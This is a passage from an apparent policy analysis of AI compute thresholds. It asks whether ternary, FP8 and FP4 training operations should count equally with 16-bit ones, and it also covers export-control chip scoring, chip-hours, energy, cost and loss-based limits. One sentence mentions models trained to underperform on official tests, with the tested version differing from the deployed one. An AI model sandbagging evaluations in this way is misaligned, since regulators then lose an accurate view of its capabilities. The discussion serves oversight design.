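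An independent test is less favourable. In *Spectra*, Kaushal, Vaidhya and colleagues (2024) trained ternary and 16-bit models at nine sizes from 99 million to 3.9 billion parameters, all on the same 300 billion tokens. At 3.9 billion, the ternary model matched the 16-bit one on benchmarks of common sense, reasoning and knowledge, but it had higher perplexity on web text, both from the collection it had trained on and from three others. The two models' perplexity was close on some other collections, such as a standard set of newspaper text. Most of what a language model learns comes from text like the web collections, so the gap there is evidence that a ternary operation adds slightly less capability than a 16-bit one, even where benchmark scores match.

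Kaushal and colleagues also trained binary models, which did worse than the ternary models at every size they tried. Results for binary (1-bit) and ternary (1.58-bit) models therefore shouldn't be pooled, although both are called "1-bit".

Their most favourable result for ternary models compares models by memory instead of operations. The 3.9-billion-parameter ternary model takes up less space than a 16-bit model with 830 million parameters and is much more capable. But it has 4.7 times as many parameters, so it took 4.7 times as many operations to train. This comparison is useful for choosing a model to run on a phone, but it doesn't show whether a ternary operation adds as much capability as a 16-bit one. The same is true of Ma and colleagues' finding that a ternary model with 3.9 billion parameters beats a 16-bit model with 3 billion while using less memory, since the ternary model took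 30% more operations.

The 3.9-billion-parameter ternary model was as prone to toxic and stereotyped output as its 16-bit counterpart, and considerably more prone than the 830-million-parameter model of similar size in memory. In this experiment, an undesirable property rose with the number of parameters and operations rather than the number of bits, which is consistent with compute thresholds that count operations equally at every precision.

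At very small scales, a ternary model can perform much worse than a 32-bit model trained with the same number of operations. *TernaryLM* (2026) compares two models with 132 million parameters, trained identically for 15 passes over 12.9 million tokens. On new text, the ternary model reached a perplexity of 58.4 and the 32-bit model 28.3 (lower is better). The 32-bit model did better even though it had memorised much of its training text, where its perplexity was 8.1. The ternary model's perplexity on the training text was 55.7, close to its result on new text. *TernaryLM* interprets this as a sign that ternary weights prevent memorisation, but a simpler explanation is that the model hadn't learned much. The experiment used only about 1.5 × 10^17 operations, so it is weak evidence about large models.

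Geens and colleagues list other published results, which range from a 1% gain in accuracy for BitNet b1.58 to a 6.2% loss for a ternary model with 16-bit activations. "Ternary" describes a family of methods, and their results vary. For instance, Kaushal and colleagues report that their 1.1-billion-parameter ternary model outperforms the slightly larger BitNet b1.58 on common-sense and reasoning tasks.

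### The 2-billion-parameter model

BitNet b1.58 2B4T is the largest ternary training run with a published token count, at about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, but it has no 16-bit counterpart. Ma and colleagues compare it with five models from other developers, which have 1 to 2 billion parameters and were trained on 1.1 to 18 trillion tokens. The models therefore differ in both the amount of training data and the number of operations.

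Qwen2.5 1.5B is the closest to BitNet in quality, averaging 55.2 over 16 benchmarks against BitNet's 54.2. Qwen has fewer parameters but was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, more than three times as many as BitNet's training. On those numbers alone, a ternary operation would seem to add more capability than a 16-bit one, and this is the case that should worry regulators most.

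The comparison can't support that conclusion, for two reasons. First, Qwen was trained on at least 9,000 tokens per parameter, well past the point where extra text adds much, because its developer wanted a small model that was cheap to run. So a 16-bit model with 2 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens might have matched or beaten BitNet's score. Second, the two models' training data differed in quality. Ma and colleagues added synthetic mathematics problems to BitNet's training data and kept their best text for the second half of training, and BitNet did particularly well on school mathematics, with 58.4% against Qwen's 56.8%.

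MiniCPM 2B is closer to BitNet in size and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. It averaged 42.1, far below BitNet. But it scored only 4.4% on school mathematics, which seems to reflect answers in the wrong format more than its true ability, and one such score lowers a 16-benchmark average by about 3 points.

BitNet did show signs of weakness on some individual tests. It scored 33.6% on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, which was lower than every rival except Gemma-3 1B. It also trailed Qwen by 7 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and by 12 on programming. A ternary weight can store at most 1.58 bits, so one would expect ternary models to run out of room for facts before general skills. These scores fit that idea, but BitNet was also trained on less than a quarter as much text as Qwen, which could produce the same pattern.

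### Larger ternary models from 2026

Two newer models are larger. OpenBMB's ternary BitCPM-CANN family runs from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and *BitCPM-CANN-8B-unquantized* is the trainable version of its largest model, with latent weights included. According to the news-feed summary *BitCPM-CANN*, the family keeps 95.7% to 97.2% of full-precision performance across 11 benchmarks. If the summary is accurate, a small deficit remains at 8 billion parameters, whereas Ma and colleagues found none at 3 billion. Neither the model page nor the summary gives the number of training tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model would exceed BitNet 2B4T's operation count after about a trillion tokens if its weights were ternary from the start.

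*Ternix* (November 2026) describes a ternary model with about 9 billion parameters. Its weights take up 2.53 GB, compared with 19.31 GB in BF16, and it averages about 50% on seven benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The paper also compares three versions of the same model: one with ternary connections only, one that adds a scaling factor for each group of weights, and one that also shares some scaling factors between groups. The third version did better than the second on six of the seven benchmarks, by an average of 1.34 points. Extra scaling factors add almost nothing to the operation count under any counting rule, so ternary models with nearly identical counts can differ in capability.

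PrismML's 27-billion-parameter ternary model is even larger, but it was made from a finished 16-bit model, so it isn't evidence of what training with ternary weights achieves.

### Does the gap close with scale?

Ma and colleagues and Kaushal and colleagues both found that the gap between ternary and 16-bit models narrows as the models grow. Kaushal and colleagues offer an information-theoretic explanation. The weights of larger 16-bit models cluster more tightly around zero, so they should take fewer bits to describe. This is less convincing than it sounds, because ternary rounding first divides the weights by their average size. The result therefore depends on the shape of the distribution and not its width. If every weight in a matrix were half as large, they would all round to the same ternary values.

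A gap in loss that narrows as models grow is also not enough to justify counting ternary and 16-bit operations equally. Suppose ternary rounding always removed three quarters of a model's effective parameters. Under Kumar and colleagues' scaling law, the gap would still shrink about tenfold between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, because larger models have less error left to remove. But a ternary model of either size would perform like a 16-bit model a quarter as large, so equal counting would be just as misleading at the larger size. Equal counting becomes accurate only if the share of parameters that remain effective rises towards one.

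Ma and colleagues' results suggest that it does. Their perplexity gap fell more than tenfold between 700 million and 1.3 billion parameters, whereas a constant share would have reduced it by a factor of only about 1.4. But they report only one pair of models at each size, and the gap at 1.3 billion is 0.04 points of perplexity, which could easily be chance.

There is another problem with this evidence. Both teams used the same amount of text at every size, so their larger models had less text per parameter:

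| Models | Tokens per parameter, smallest | Tokens per parameter, largest |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 100 billion tokens | 143 | 33 |
| Kaushal and colleagues, 300 billion tokens | 3,030 | 77 |

The gap may have narrowed because the models were larger, or because they were trained on fewer tokens per parameter. Developers of frontier models increase the data along with the size, so ternary models would benefit at 10^25 operations only if size explains the narrowing. The data explanation would fit the Capybara law, in which the penalty for low precision grows with data, and the difference between the two teams' largest models. Ma and colleagues found no gap in perplexity at 33 tokens per parameter, while Kaushal and colleagues still found one at 77, although their methods differ in other ways too.

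By contrast, the comparison with StableLM used 667 training tokens per parameter, and the ternary model did slightly better. *Ternary Mamba* (2026), which covers ternary training of a model from the attention-free Mamba family, also reports that more training keeps helping. Perplexity fell from 21.67 to 20.65 as training rose from 102 million to 307 million tokens, and the paper extrapolates that the model would match 16-bit performance between 1 and 10 billion tokens. The paper cautions that this extrapolation rests on four points. The last point also used a higher learning rate than the two before it.

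Counting a ternary operation the same as a 16-bit one seems roughly right for ternary models with 3 to 4 billion parameters trained on moderate amounts of data. The error probably makes these models look slightly more capable than they are. In the few results where a ternary model is ahead, the lead is small enough that better tuning could explain it, and none of these results is good evidence that ternary operations add more capability than 16-bit ones.

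### How far the tests are from the legal thresholds

The largest properly controlled comparison is Kaushal and colleagues' pair with 3.9 billion parameters, at about 7 × 10^21 operations for each model.

| Ternary run | Operations | Factor below 10^25 | 16-bit counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushal and colleagues, 3.9 billion parameters | 7.0 × 10^21 | 1,400 | Same team, same data |
| BitNet b1.58, 3 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^22 | 280 | StableLM-3B, another developer |
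| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 4.8 × 10^22 | 210 | None |

Kaushal and colleagues' models span a factor of about 40 in operations, and applying their trend to the European threshold means extending it by a further factor of about 1,400. On the logarithmic scale that researchers use for such trends, that extension is about twice as long as the range they measured. The American threshold, 10^26, is ten times higher than the European one.

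Researchers could close part of this gap fairly cheaply with four training runs of 10^23 operations each. A run of that size can train a model with 29 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, or one with 2.9 billion on 2,000. Training a ternary and a 16-bit version of each model would separate the effect of size from the effect of data. At the prices Heim and Koessler assume, the four runs would cost about $280,000 in total.

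## Ranking the same models by operations, bits, energy and cost

Nobody has published a ternary training run near 10^25 operations, so this section compares measures by ranking hypothetical runs at that scale, using the speeds, energies and loss estimates from the last three sections. If the purpose of a threshold is to find capable models, counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, ranks them better than weighting operations by bits or energy. The most likely error with equal counting is ranking a low-precision model too high.

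### How much to discount one operation

A forward operation in BitNet combines a ternary weight with an 8-bit activation, while an ordinary model combines two 16-bit numbers. Equal counting treats the two operations as the same. A rule that looks only at the wider of the two numbers compares 8 bits with 16, so the ternary operation counts half. Engineers also use a measure called bit operations, which multiplies the two bit widths:

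(16 × 16) ÷ (1.58 × 8) ≈ 20

The energy estimates in the BitNet papers imply even larger reductions, by factors of about 38 for a complete model with 30 billion parameters and 71 for matrix multiplication alone.

All these factors describe the forward pass, which is only a third of the operations in training. If a rule divides the forward product by *k* and counts the rest in full, the total for the run falls by a factor of:

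3 ÷ (2 + 1/*k*)

| Rule | Discount for one forward operation | Discount for a whole run, forward product only | Discount for a whole run, rule applied to all three products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wider of the two numbers | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bit widths multiplied | 20 | 1.46 | 4.6 |
| Modelled energy, complete model | 38 | 1.48 | 2.2 |
| Modelled energy, matrix products | 71 | 1.49 | 2.2 |

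Dividing the forward product's operation count by 71 therefore lowers the total by a factor of only 1.49. A rule that made just this reduction could bring a run below the European threshold only if the run's full count were under 1.5 × 10^25.

The last column applies each rule to the gradients too. The rule that uses the wider number doesn't discount them, because both gradient products involve 16-bit numbers. Multiplying the bit widths gives a 4.6-fold discount, but ternary hardware could save threefold at best. The excess arises because the rule halves the count for the weight gradients, which combine 16-bit gradients with 8-bit activations. A chip would normally convert the activations to 16 bits first and save nothing on this step.

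### Eight runs and five measures

The next table compares four runs near the European threshold and four near the American one. It rests on these assumptions:

- Bit-weighted counting uses the wider number and sets a 16-bit operation to 1. An FP8 operation then counts as a half and an FP4 operation as a quarter. A ternary run counts as five sixths of its operations, because only the forward product is narrower than 16 bits.
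- Arithmetic energy follows the BitNet papers' 7 nm estimates, which don't cover FP8 or FP4. For those formats, the table assumes that the energy of a multiplication falls with the square of the bit width and that sums stay at 16 bits. The ternary figures assume a chip that avoids the multiplications, and no such chip is available for training.
- Chip-hours use the speeds Nvidia measured on B200s. The ternary runs get the BF16 speed minus a 4.5% overhead, since today's chips don't speed them up.
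- The last column estimates capability as the size of the BF16 run that would do equally well. The higher figure assumes that every operation adds as much capability as a BF16 one, and the lower figure uses Kumar and colleagues' effective parameters.

Ranks within each group of four are in brackets.

| Run | Equal counting (10^25 operations) | Bit-weighted (10^25) | Arithmetic energy (GWh) | Chip-hours (millions) | Equivalent BF16 run (10^25 operations) |
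|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BF16 | 0.9 (4th) | 0.9 (2nd) | 0.6 (joint 1st) | 2.1 (2nd) | 0.9 |
| Smaller FP8 | 1.1 (3rd) | 0.55 (3rd) | 0.4 (3rd) | 2.0 (3rd) | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Smaller FP4 | 1.2 (2nd) | 0.3 (4th) | 0.3 (4th) | 1.8 (4th) | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Smaller ternary | 2.0 (1st) | 1.7 (1st) | 0.6 (joint 1st) | 5.0 (1st) | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Larger BF16 | 15 (1st) | 15 (1st) | 10.4 (1st) | 35.8 (1st) | 15 |
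| Larger FP8 | 12 (2nd) | 6.0 (3rd) | 4.1 (2nd) | 21.7 (2nd) | 11.2 to 12 |
| Larger FP4 | 11 (3rd) | 2.8 (4th) | 2.8 (3rd) | 16.5 (4th) | 7.7 to 11 |
| Larger ternary | 7.5 (4th) | 6.3 (2nd) | 2.3 (4th) | 18.7 (3rd) | 1.9 to 7.5 |

Counting operations equally at every precision ranks the larger runs correctly by capability under both the optimistic and the pessimistic estimates. The low-precision runs have lower counts, and each of their operations adds no more capability than a BF16 operation, so correcting for precision can only widen the gaps.

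The smaller runs are the difficult case because the low-precision models have higher operation counts than the BF16 model. If each operation adds the same capability, counting all operations equally is again correct. If the pessimistic estimates are right, the BF16 model is more capable than the FP4 and ternary models, yet it is the only one of the three below the European threshold. The ternary estimate is the least reliable and probably too low.

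The same estimates indicate how much larger one model's operation count must be than another's before a ranking by operations can be trusted. On the pessimistic figures, an FP8 run needs 7% more operations than a BF16 run to match it, an FP4 run needs 44% more, and a ternary run needs four times as many. A regulator can ignore the 7% difference, which is well inside the Commission's 30% margin, but the 44% difference is just outside it.

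Bit-weighted counting does worse. Of the smaller runs, only the ternary one would stay above 10^25, and of the larger runs, only the BF16 one would stay above 10^26. The smaller FP4 run would have a third of the BF16 run's official total, although the two models would probably be about equally capable. Energy weighting gives the smaller BF16 and ternary runs the same total, because the ternary run has 2.2 times as many operations but each uses 2.2 times less energy. On today's chips, which multiply ternary weights as BF16 numbers, the ternary run would use about 1.4 GWh for its arithmetic and rank first.

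Counting operations equally at every precision is a poor way to rank runs by the resources they use. The smaller BF16 run has the lowest operation count in its group but takes more chip time than either the FP8 or the FP4 run.

### The same chips on both sides of the threshold

Faster low-precision hardware creates the opposite problem, because a developer can cross a threshold without spending any more. Suppose a developer has 4,000 B200s for 20 days. At the speed Nvidia measured in BF16, they perform about 8 × 10^24 operations. NVFP4 training was 1.59 times as fast in Nvidia's test, so the same chips would perform:

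8 × 10^24 × 1.59 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25

Both runs would cost the developer the same, but only the FP4 run would exceed the European threshold. A firm could fairly object to this if the threshold is supposed to spare developers with modest budgets. Treating the runs differently is probably correct as a judgement about capability, because the FP4 run processes 59% more text or trains a larger model. Even on the pessimistic estimate, it would match a BF16 run of about 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is slightly larger than the BF16 run the developer could afford.

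Bit-weighted counting would overcorrect, giving the FP4 run an official total of about 3 × 10^24 and letting the developer perform 4 × 10^25 operations in FP4 before reaching the threshold. That would take 6 million chip-hours, compared with 2.4 million for 10^25 operations in BF16. Under bit-weighting, each FP4 operation counts as a quarter of a BF16 operation, but Nvidia's actual training run was only 1.59 times as fast in FP4 as in BF16.

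A ternary run would instead lower the operation count slightly. With its 4.5% overhead on current hardware, those 4,000 chips would perform about 7.7 × 10^24 operations.

### How US export rules score a chip

Bit-weighted counting already has a place in American law, but for chips. The export rules give every advanced chip a score called total processing performance, or TPP. The technical notes to entry 3A090 of the control list define it as:

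TPP = peak speed, in trillions of operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, and the bit length is taken from the longer of the two numbers multiplied. If a chip supports several formats, its highest score is used. In the 2023 version of the rule, a score of 4,800 was enough to bring a data-centre chip under the main controls, whether it came from 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

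The Nvidia H100 therefore scores nearly the same at both precisions:

BF16: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

FP8: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Its speed doubles when the numbers are half as long, so its score stays the same. That doubling is a design choice. The GB300's peak speed in FP4 is six times its BF16 speed, so its score is 1.5 times as high at 4 bits as at 16. For Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, forum user Vladimir_Nesov, in a reply under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), puts the FP8 speed at 4.4 times the BF16 speed, which would make the score 2.2 times as high at 8 bits as at 16.

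The measure was still in use in 2026. The regulations as they stood in August, reproduced by CustomsMobile, instruct licence applicants to add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment. The newest change came on 19 November in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Bureau's summary covers rented access to chips in overseas data centres, licences for five more countries and tighter checks on manufacturers, and lists no change to how the rules score performance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main changes in similar terms.

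TPP is also only one of the rule's three criteria, alongside performance density and what the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip for. *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, checked more than 900 chips against these criteria and found that the rule's wording can catch ordinary processors that officials may not have had in mind.

In 2006, American officials stopped counting short word-length operations in their measure of computer performance. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the earlier score, which included them, failed to distinguish cheap, widely available machines from the specialised vector computers that mattered more to national security. The replacement counted only floating-point operations of at least 64 bits. Officials began counting shorter operations again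 with TPP, after neural networks had made them valuable.

A chip needs a single score that covers every number format, because the exporter can't know which one the buyer will use. The score also has to stop manufacturers from getting under the limit by quoting speeds in a favourable format. A score for models serves a different purpose, because the format of a finished training run is known and the regulator wants to find out what the operations achieved.

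Multiplying a chip's TPP by its running time and utilisation gives a bit-weighted count of the work it did. This count roughly measures chip use, but it is a poor measure of training because an hour on an H100 counts the same in BF16 and FP8, even though the FP8 run can process up to twice as much text and probably produces a better model.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, left models and chips under separate measures. According to Casper and colleagues, the rule sought to control exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the export rules continued to rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026.

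TPP would make little allowance for a ternary chip's short weights. The rule uses the bit length of the longer input, so with 8-bit activations it would treat the chip as an 8-bit one. The manufacturer might argue that the chip performs no multiply-accumulates because it only adds and subtracts, much as a developer might argue that integer additions fall outside the European definition.

### Chip time, electricity and money

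Chip-hours are the easiest measure for an outsider to check. Erben and colleagues point out that cloud companies already record customers' usage for billing and performance monitoring. Regulators could compare those records with what a developer declares. This check has gaps, since a developer can split its work between several providers or own the data centre itself, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

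The records also don't show the precision the chips used, which a regulator must know to convert hours to operations. If a cloud provider reports 1.9 million hours on B200s, the customer may have performed 8 × 10^24 operations in BF16 or 1.3 × 10^25 in FP4, so the regulator couldn't tell which side of the European threshold the run was on. Erben and colleagues answered critics who said compute rules fail to deal with quantisation by arguing that hardware-based estimates stay consistent whatever the developer's quantisation choices. This is true of the hours, but not of operations estimated from the hours alone.

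The problem also matters for international agreements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Monitoring would begin at clusters of 16 H100s, which it calculates would need 730 days to reach that limit. This figure matches the H100's BF16 peak with no idle time, or its FP8 peak at 50% utilisation. At 40% utilisation in BF16, which is more typical, the run would take five years. Sixteen B200s training in FP4 at the speed Nvidia measured would need about 13 months, so inspectors would have much less time to find an illegal run.

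Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing in GPU-hours and let auditors check the records to verify that they have shifted chips away from capabilities research. For that purpose, the share of hours matters more than the number of operations. They estimate that strict auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. But a company with several kinds of chip has to convert their hours to a common unit, and the conversion depends on numerical precision. A B200 is about twice as fast as an H100 in BF16, and about four times as fast if each chip uses its fastest format.

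Electricity is a weaker basis for a threshold. Meters can record a data centre's use, and unusual consumption can help reveal a hidden cluster, but the total for a training run depends on the chips and cooling as well as the model. By the BitNet papers' estimates, an FP16 multiplication takes about three times as much energy at 45 nm as at 7 nm. Under an energy threshold, the same model would count as bigger if it were trained on older chips. Nor can any meter separately measure the energy used for arithmetic. A B200 can draw about 1,000 watts, so the smaller BF16 run could use about 2.1 GWh, more than three times the estimate for its arithmetic.

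Spending is closer to what legislators care about when they want to spare small firms. At $3 per chip-hour, which roughly matches Erben and colleagues' figure of $7 million for 10^25 operations, the smaller runs would cost $6.4 million in BF16, $6 million in FP8, $5.4 million in FP4 and $15 million with ternary weights. Auditors can check invoices, but Erben and colleagues note that there is no standard for which costs to include, such as salaries or failed experiments. They also estimate that the price of an operation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so after five years a fixed spending limit would allow about 4.5 times as many operations, even with no change in precision.

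Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with the rules applying to models that exceed either one. SB 1047, by contrast, applied only to models that exceeded both. Triggering the rules on either threshold makes them harder to avoid, because a developer who pays people to write training data spends a lot of money but uses little compute, while one who generates the data with a model uses a lot of compute but spends little money. Low-precision training strengthens the case for this approach because it is a new way for cost and compute to diverge.

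They also want developers to file itemised accounts that auditors can check, showing the calculation and any estimates for each activity. If those accounts listed the number format and peak speed used for each stage of training, a regulator could recompute the total under any of the rules above.

### Effective compute and prediction error

Effective compute is the number of operations that a fixed reference method would have needed to reach the same performance. The last column of the table of runs gives an estimate of it. In principle this solves the precision problem, because a ternary run's total is based on its performance.

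The conversion factor is hard to set because it may change with the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements to training help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. The benefit of ternary weights may also grow in larger runs, or it may shrink. A factor measured at 7 × 10^21 operations, the size of the largest properly controlled ternary comparison, could therefore be wrong at 10^25. Only the developer can run the experiments needed to find out, so an outsider would have to take the result largely on trust.

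Using pretraining loss, a model's prediction error before any later training, avoids the conversion. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies set common limits on this loss, and pass each limit only once their methods for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour have reached an agreed milestone. A loss limit would need no adjustment for precision, since a ternary model that had learned less would have a higher loss, however many operations its training took.

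But the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model tries tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, names this as a drawback and publishes Anthropic's loss curve. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 compared with 149. Companies also measure loss on different text, so their figures are hard to compare.

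A regulator could estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, which Erben and colleagues suggest as a spot check on developers who declare a total below the threshold. For a low-precision model, the estimate would be roughly the compute of a BF16 run that reached the same scores. If ternary operations do add less capability, an honest developer's declared total would be higher than the estimate, which is harmless. The check would do little to expose a developer who understated the operation count of a ternary model.

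Benchmark scores measure a model's capability directly, regardless of its numerical precision. Their main disadvantage is that they are available only after training. A developer can also train a model to do badly on the tests, and the version that officials test may not be the one that users get.

### Precision beside the other sources of error

The largest plausible error from ternary weights is a factor of four. Operation counts misrank conventional models by similar or larger factors.

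Better algorithms and data alone reduce the compute needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year, according to earlier research that MIRI cites, and more recent data suggest a faster rate. At a factor of three per year, NVFP4's speed advantage of 1.59 equals about five months of progress, and the pessimistic ternary factor equals about fifteen months. A BF16 model could therefore need only a ninth of the compute used by a BF16 model trained two years earlier to reach the same capability.

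Even models from the same period can need very different amounts of compute to reach the same score. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment written largely by an AI model, compares three older families of language models trained without distillation or synthetic data. On one test of common sense, Gopher, from 2021, matched Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter found no clear explanation for the gap. Newer models are generally more efficient, so a regulator who adjusted compute only for a model's date would have misjudged these models even more.

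Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model, can leave much more compute out of the count. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT's own training compute would therefore be about 33 times too low as a guide to its capability. The Commission's guidelines exclude the teacher's training from the total, but Casper and colleagues would include it, and call leaving it out the "distillation loophole". They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose well-known $6 million budget leaves out the cost of R1, the stronger model that helped to train it.

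Training after pre-training further weakens the link between operations and capability. When the European Union was drafting the AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of all training compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended concentrating on pre-training and leaving out fine-tuning, so that developers wouldn't have to measure again after every small change. The same year, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI assumes that o1 was built from GPT-4o and compares the two. o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science, up from 48% for GPT-4o, and its additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when it ran, which training compute doesn't include.

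Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to grow almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models. The usual totals also omit other contributions, such as the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning and the tools a finished model can use. A regulator with limited time would gain more from addressing these than from refining how it treats bit widths.

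### Most Claude models of 2026 used under 10^26

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the best evidence of how far the American threshold has fallen behind. He said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) adds that some were well below that figure. According to forum user backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training.

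He attributed much of the recent improvement to algorithms and argued that a threshold of 10^26 could miss highly capable models. He blamed the threshold for leaving an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had reported in September that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, apparently the same incident, and that state senator Scott Wiener considered this a mistake.

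Anthropic's draft bill sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The company had supported 10^26 in California as a starting point, but since June it has recommended the lower figure for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently and so has more of them between the two thresholds. His claim is hard to check because other developers keep their training totals secret.

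His figures are hard to reconcile with the 10^27 operations that EconoTimes reports David Sacks gave for leading models. Both men could be right, since "most" allows for a few much larger runs. In his reply under backslashN's post, Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26 and that several versions of the mid-sized Opus did not. If so, the tenfold gap between the American and European thresholds determines which of the leading developer's models the law covers, and any rule about precision would change the outcome much less.

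McCandlish's statement doesn't give the precision of the operations. Precision doesn't affect the total when all operations count equally, but it affects what outsiders can infer about the hardware. At the speeds Nvidia measured on B200s, 10^26 operations take about 24 million chip-hours in BF16 and 15 million in FP4. Nesov had estimated that one generation of Opus took 3 × 10^26 operations in FP8, the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. After the statement, he revised his guess to about 25,000, partly by assuming that Anthropic had trained the model in BF16.

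## Models that are only run at low precision

Many low-bit models began as ordinary ones. A developer who trains in BF16 and then rounds the weights has already performed the operations that a threshold counts, and rounding doesn't remove them. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.26 × 10^25

The model is above the European threshold, and so is every rounded copy of it, including one on a home computer. The hardware that runs the copy can be very modest, because the memory for the weights is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight:

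| Bits per weight | Memory for 70 billion weights | Hardware that could hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | Two 80 GB data-centre chips |
| 4 | 35 GB | One 80 GB data-centre chip |
| 1.58 | 13.9 GB | A 16 GB gaming graphics card |

Scaling factors raise the 4-bit figure to between 37 and 39 GB and the ternary one to about 15 GB. A running model also stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation, and rounding the weights doesn't shrink these. A model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B stores about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits, or 10.5 GB for a conversation of 32,000 tokens. At that length, even the ternary version would not fit on the gaming card.

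### What rounding costs in quality

Four recent papers give measurements. *Beyond 4 bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares rounding methods at 4 and 2 bits, and *All for 1-Bit* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes down to 1 bit. The other two test reasoning models: *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) and *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026).

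| Bits | Model | Test | 16-bit score | Rounded score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | Question answering | 71.0 | 69.3 | Sukthanker and colleagues |
| 4 | Phi-4-mini | School mathematics and programming | 73.2 | 65.8 | Sukthanker and colleagues |
| 3 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Competition mathematics | 85.6 | 47.0 | Lotfi and colleagues |
| 2 | Phi-4-mini | Question answering | 71.0 | 29.3 | Sukthanker and colleagues |
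| 2 | Qwen3-32B | Competition mathematics | 93.0 | 65.0 | Alimaskina and colleagues |
| 2 | Qwen3-8B | Competition mathematics | 92.4 | 17.2 | Alimaskina and colleagues |
| 1 | Llama-3-70B | Seven general tests | 79.1 | 61.8 | Zhao and colleagues |
| 1 | Llama-3-8B | Seven general tests | 72.5 | 45.5 | Zhao and colleagues |

Rounding to 4 bits, which researchers often call nearly lossless, does little harm to question answering, but it lowered Phi-4-mini's scores on mathematics and programming by over 7 points. At 3 bits, the loss depends on the rounding method and the model's size. A different method kept the 1.5-billion-parameter model at 71.6, and a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family lost only about 4 points on average with the worse of the two methods. At 2 bits with simple rounding, Phi-4-mini did no better than guessing, which scores about 29% on those tests.

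Labels below 2 bits can understate how much storage a model needs. Zhao and colleagues calculate that earlier "1-bit" methods store 2.5 to 3.5 bits per weight once scales and exceptions are included. Their own 1-bit limit applies only to the weights in the linear layers, and their 1-bit version of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 1.56 GB, or about 1.55 bits per parameter.

Their results also show how much less capable a rounded model can be than expected from its operation count. At 2.5 bits, Llama-3-70B averaged 72.3, about the same as the 16-bit Llama-3-8B at 72.5. Meta trained both on about 15 trillion tokens, so the larger model took nearly nine times as many operations to train. The 2.5-bit model was better at predicting text, with a perplexity of 4.5 against 6.1, but at 1 bit the 70B model did worse than the 8B model on both measures. For a regulator, this error is on the safe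 side, because the operation count overstates the rounded copy's capability and the developer still has the original.

### Why 2 bits takes more than rounding

Two bits give each weight only four values. Sukthanker and colleagues measured the squared rounding error as a share of the squared size of the weights. Ordinary rounding gave an error of 25% or more, and choosing the best four values reduced it to about 12%. For weights that follow a bell curve, no two-bit method can get below 6.25%.

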